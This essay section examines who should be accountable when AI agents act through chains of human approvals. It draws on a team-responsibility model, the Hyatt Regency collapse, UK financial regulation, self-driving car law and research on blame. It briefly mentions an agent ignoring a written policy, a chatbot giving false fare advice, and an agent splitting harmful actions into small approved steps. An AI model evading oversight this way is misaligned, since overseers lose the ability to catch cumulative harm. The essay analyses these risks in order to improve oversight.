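In *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, Li and Schnedler (2024) use a mathematical model to explain why a team can do worse when everybody is responsible than when one person is. *Management Science* published the paper in 2025.

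In the model, a manager promises each team member a bonus if a project succeeds, and success requires work from at least two members. One member, chosen at random, gets the chance to take charge, which means doing her own part first and asking the others for help. If she passes, another member gets the chance, and this continues until one takes charge or all have passed. Members can see one another's moves, so they can't fail through a misunderstanding. The manager sees only whether the project succeeded.

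The manager also dislikes punishing innocent people, and the results depend on this assumption. Li and Schnedler count a member as really responsible for a failure only if her choice caused it and others could have expected her to bring about success. In their example, Linda prepares a report and leaves Robert to finish and submit it while she attends an important client meeting. Robert goes home early. Linda could have skipped her meeting, but nobody expected her to, so only Robert is responsible. Li and Schnedler prove that at most one member can be really responsible for a failure, because once one member has made failure certain, nobody expects the others to bring about success.

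Suppose three members share responsibility. Each has a $10,000 bonus at stake, and wrongly withholding one would trouble the manager as much as losing $25,000. If nobody takes charge, the culprit is whoever had the last chance to do so, but the manager doesn't know who that was. Any member she picks has a 2 in 3 chance of being innocent. Withholding that member's bonus would save $10,000, but the risk of wronging an innocent member is as bad for her as losing about $16,700, so she pays all three. The members foresee this, so none of them does any work.

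Now suppose the manager names one member as responsible, and company rules let the manager withhold only that member's bonus. The other two have no reason to take charge, so the named member knows the project depends on her. If it fails, the manager knows whom to blame and will withhold her bonus. So she does her part and asks the others for help, and the project succeeds.

Without the rule protecting the others, the title would change nothing, because each member could again hope that somebody else would take charge. Naming one person also fails if the members ignore requests for help. It is unnecessary if only one of them can get the others to cooperate, or if the manager is willing to withhold everybody's bonus.

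Li and Schnedler report no experiment of their own, and their model addresses a different problem from the seven-copies case. In the model, team members know what success requires and are tempted not to work, whereas the six managers did their work without knowing the total. The storage company also has a record of who approved what, which the manager in the model lacks.

Still, the model is a warning to a company that names its head of storage as owner and then disciplines all six managers. Li and Schnedler also note that if the result depends partly on chance, the manager must be willing to blame an innocent person occasionally. A storage fault depends partly on chance, so a company that looks only at the result will sometimes punish an owner who did everything right.

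### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Missouri, like several other American states, holds licensed engineers personally responsible for plans that carry their seal. This rule already applied on July 17, 1981, when two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186.

In the original design, six steel rods hung from the roof and ran through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway directly below it. Separate nuts on the rods supported each walkway. Havens Steel, which made the steelwork, had trouble fabricating this design and proposed two sets of rods instead, one from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and another from there to the second-floor walkway. The lower walkway then hung from the upper one, so the fourth-floor connections had to carry both walkways.

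The connections were too weak even in the original design. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (National Bureau of Standards, 1982) estimated that they would have had about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. The change doubled the load, which cut that to about 30%. When the walkways fell, an estimated 63 people were on them, and the load on a fourth-floor connection was at most 31% of what a connection designed to the code should have been able to carry. The investigators concluded that the original design would have held that evening, even though it also violated the code.

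The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings for the new arrangement. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals describes how each party relied on somebody else.

| Party | What they did | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Havens Steel | Drew the connection for fabrication | Engineers' drawings that appeared to show a finished design |
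| Daniel Duncan, project engineer | Approved the second set of rods without the necessary calculations | Havens, which he said he had meant to design the connection |
| Jack Gillum, head of the engineering firm | Put his seal on the structural drawings | Duncan's work and Havens's expertise |
| Architect | Asked Duncan about the change | Duncan's assurance that it was safe |

The court rejected the engineers' argument that the architect had asked only about the appearance of the rods. A technician at the engineering firm also asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one set to two. Duncan replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept."

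The engineers had another chance to check the walkways after part of the lobby's roof structure collapsed during construction. The owner paid them extra to check the design of the whole lobby, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

### What the seal meant

The state licensing board revoked the licences of Duncan, Gillum and their firm, and the court upheld the decision in 1988. The court accepted that the danger came from a combination of acts and omissions, any one of which might have been harmless alone. The board could therefore judge the engineers' conduct as a whole, without showing that each act or omission was grossly negligent. The same approach would suit an owner who is supposed to watch a cumulative outcome.

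Gillum said that he could not accept responsibility for drawings by Havens's employees because he had no authority over them. The principle is sensible, but he did have authority over the drawings themselves, since his firm had a contractual duty to review them and could have rejected them. Under Missouri law, his seal made him responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing, and he had not. The court held that he could delegate the work but not the responsibility, and that the custom of leaving such connections to the steelmaker was no defence.

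The court also said the discipline did not depend on the collapse. The engineers had breached their duty, at the latest, when their design went into the building with their approval. The third-floor walkway, which did not fall, had a "high probability" of failing during its lifetime, so they would have deserved criticism even if nobody had been hurt. Judging owners by their conduct makes blame depend less on luck, although here the board filed its complaint only after 114 people had died.

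Gillum took the blame and, on the court's findings, deserved it. But making him responsible in advance did not prevent the collapse, partly because he did not believe he was responsible for this connection. Li and Schnedler assume that everybody knows who is responsible. Missouri had something like their protective rule, since its licensing law exempted the steelmaker's employees from the board's discipline, but this did not help while Gillum thought the connection was those employees' job. Before a plan runs, a company should ask the owner to say in her own words what she is responsible for.

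Engineers can perform this duty. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects*, the Supreme Court of Missouri ruled unanimously that an engineer had done his duty when he reviewed an architect's plans, modified them to meet the city's requirements and sealed them. The Hyatt case doesn't show that seals are useless either, since we don't know how many weak connections other engineers have caught because their licences were at risk.

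### Senior managers in British finance

After the financial crisis that began in 2007, British regulators struggled to penalize senior bankers, who could say that a committee had made the decision or that nobody had told them. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which began for banks in 2016 and later covered most financial firms. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists for regulators the parts of the business that person answers for.

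If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalize the manager, but only by showing that she failed to take steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament originally intended managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the regime began. The statement therefore identifies whom to investigate, but the regulator still has to establish fault.

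When TSB moved to a new computer system in April 2018, many customers had trouble using their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The supplier had assured him it was ready, and the authority thought he should have examined that assurance more carefully. Like Gillum, he had trusted another firm's expertise on work he was supposed to oversee.

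Regulators have published few penalties against senior managers, and it is unclear why. Managers may have become more careful, or regulators may find cases too hard to prove or start too few investigations. The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, mainly through surveys and interviews, and most respondents thought it had improved behaviour. But respondents had reason to sound positive because their regulator was asking. Banks also faced new rules on pay and capital after the crisis, so any improvement might have had other causes.

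### Reasonable steps and AI

The regime doesn't state how much a senior manager must know about an AI system in her area. In December 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, ruled out special rules for AI. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that the technology changes every three to six months and that the FCA would step in only for "egregious failures that are not dealt with", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025).

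In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) quotes evidence to the committee that firms had "little practical clarity on how to apply existing rules". But Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026) presents the industry's view that any new standards would duplicate the regime's already extensive rules and guidance.

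The FCA also commissioned the Mills Review, which appeared in July 2026 and left the Senior Managers regime unchanged. Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) lists the review's five levels of AI autonomy. At the "Approver" level, AI prepares the work and a human signs off on key steps, while at the "Observer" level, AI carries out approved actions and a human monitors it. A firm could move from one level to the other without changing anyone's statement of responsibilities, even though the people who used to sign off would then see much less.

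The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on October 19. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, seeking information and expertise where they need it. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions, and arrangements added later left gaps in accountability. These findings modestly support naming an owner before a plan runs, though they are a regulator's observations rather than a comparison of firms.

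According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA will expect firms to be able to explain who oversees their AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. But the FCA's publication creates no new expectations, and firms have to judge for themselves what is proportionate. The committee had asked the FCA to be more precise than this.

Suppose a bank's agent raises thousands of customers' credit limits in small increments, and staff approve each one. The senior manager for lending could say that her staff had followed the approval procedure. But it would be hard to say she had taken reasonable steps if she never looked at how much the bank had agreed to lend in total.

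### A company as the owner

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an organization responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Each type of car the government authorizes to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This entity must be of good repute and have the money and competence to do the job. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorization if the car no longer drives safely and legally.

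The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company. That person keeps other duties, such as having insurance. This resembles Li and Schnedler's solution, in which one party is responsible and the others are safe from punishment. The company can also change the software and knows far more about it than the person in the seat.

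The human's protection can end if the car asks her to take over and the time allowed runs out. She might have been watching a film, and would suddenly be responsible for a situation the software created. Whether that is fair depends largely on how much warning she gets.

As at the storage company, somebody inside the firm still has to track the combined effect of changes. Small software updates could each pass their tests but together make the car drive worse in heavy rain. The Act gives the company a strong reason to appoint somebody to watch for this, but there is no record yet of whether companies do so effectively, because the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027.

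### The moral crumple zone

Critics fear that named human owners mainly serve to protect everyone else from blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed this idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human who takes the blame can likewise protect an automated system and the organization behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude stalled the plane. People made serious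 mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that the public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and gave too little weight to the systems that had put the operators and pilots in that position.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car was driving itself while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked at a phone. Uber had decided to rely on one person to watch a system that seldom needed intervention. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had failed to watch the road, but they also criticized Uber for doing too little to keep its safety drivers attentive.

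Medsker and Virmani (2026) apply Elish's idea to AI agents in *The accountability vacuum*. They argue that a required human review often gives a company both a legal defence and somebody to blame. They see the engineer involved in the Kiro outage, which Amazon attributed to "user error", as an example. That claim goes too far, because they describe no penalty, and a company can attribute an accident to user error without holding the employee liable for it.

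Medsker and Virmani also describe a case in which the company could not pass on the blame. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, incorrect advice about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt C$812. No employee had checked the chatbot's answer. If an employee had approved it, Moffatt would presumably still have won, but the airline could have blamed that employee internally.

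### Who people blame when a human could have stopped it

Experiments give the critics some support. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both had, they blamed the human more. An approver who passes an agent's bad request is rather like the human who could have corrected the car.

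But following an AI system's advice can protect people from blame. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in cases where a patient had been harmed. These jurors judged doctors more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, doctors got no comparable protection from rejecting the advice.

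Deleting a "redundant" copy looks like standard treatment, so jurors of this kind might be lenient with the six managers. They might be harsher if they saw the managers as drivers who had failed to brake. The two experiments don't show which comparison is better, because each tested a single decision that led directly to harm. As far as I know, nobody has tested how people divide blame between an AI agent and a series of humans who each approved a harmless-looking part of its plan.

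### Telling an owner from a scapegoat

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls it scapegoating to punish people for their role alone when they do not meet the other conditions for blame.

Medsker and Virmani say that a person overseeing an agent needs to know why it proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result. The person also needs time to think, and the system itself must enforce a refusal, since an agent can ignore a written policy. We should add that an owner needs resources, because a right to inspect everything is of little use without staff to do it.

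The table compares four people on these points.

| Person | Information | Authority | Time | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillum at the Hyatt | Available if he had looked | Could reject the drawings | Months | Other engineers, and a fee for the extra check |
| Uber's safety driver | The road, but no timely warning from the software | Could brake | Seconds | Her own attention |
| A storage manager | One copy and a label | Could refuse one deletion | Enough for one request | A telephone |
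| The head of storage as owner | The running total | Could stop the agent | As long as the plan runs | Whatever the company provides |

Gillum had everything an owner needs and did not use it, so it is hard to see him as a scapegoat. The storage managers lacked the most important information. The safety driver's case is harder to judge. She could have braked if she had been watching, but few people can concentrate on a machine for hours when they almost never have to intervene.

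A company can test whether a named owner is able to prevent harm before anything goes wrong. It could ask the head of storage how many copies of the data will remain after all the pending deletions, and then ask her to stop the agent. If she needs a week to find the number, or cannot stop the agent, the company has only appointed someone to blame. A larger penalty would not make the data safer, because she would still have no way to protect it.

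### How little we know about prevention

There is hardly any evidence on whether naming an owner reduces accidents. The cases above are well known because something went wrong, and we rarely hear about an owner who stopped a bad plan. Comparing plans that have owners with plans that don't could also mislead us, because companies are more likely to name an owner for a dangerous plan. Plans with owners might then have more accidents even if the owners help.

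The Senior Managers regime took effect for banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in December 2019. Researchers could in principle compare firms already covered with those not yet covered, but insurers are not much like banks, and the pandemic began within months of the last extension.

A company that runs many AI plans could get better evidence by randomly choosing which plans have a named owner, while giving every plan the same technical safeguards. Suppose 5% of plans without an owner lead to serious harm, and naming an owner halves that rate. The company would need about 900 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 400 plans a year, that would take four and a half years.

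Near misses are more common than harm, so the company could learn from them faster. If they occur in 20% of plans without an owner and 10% of plans with one, about 200 plans in each group, or one year's worth, would be enough to detect the difference. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA already wants firms to include significant AI near misses in their incident reporting. But an owner who expects blame for a near miss has a reason not to report it, so someone else would have to count them.
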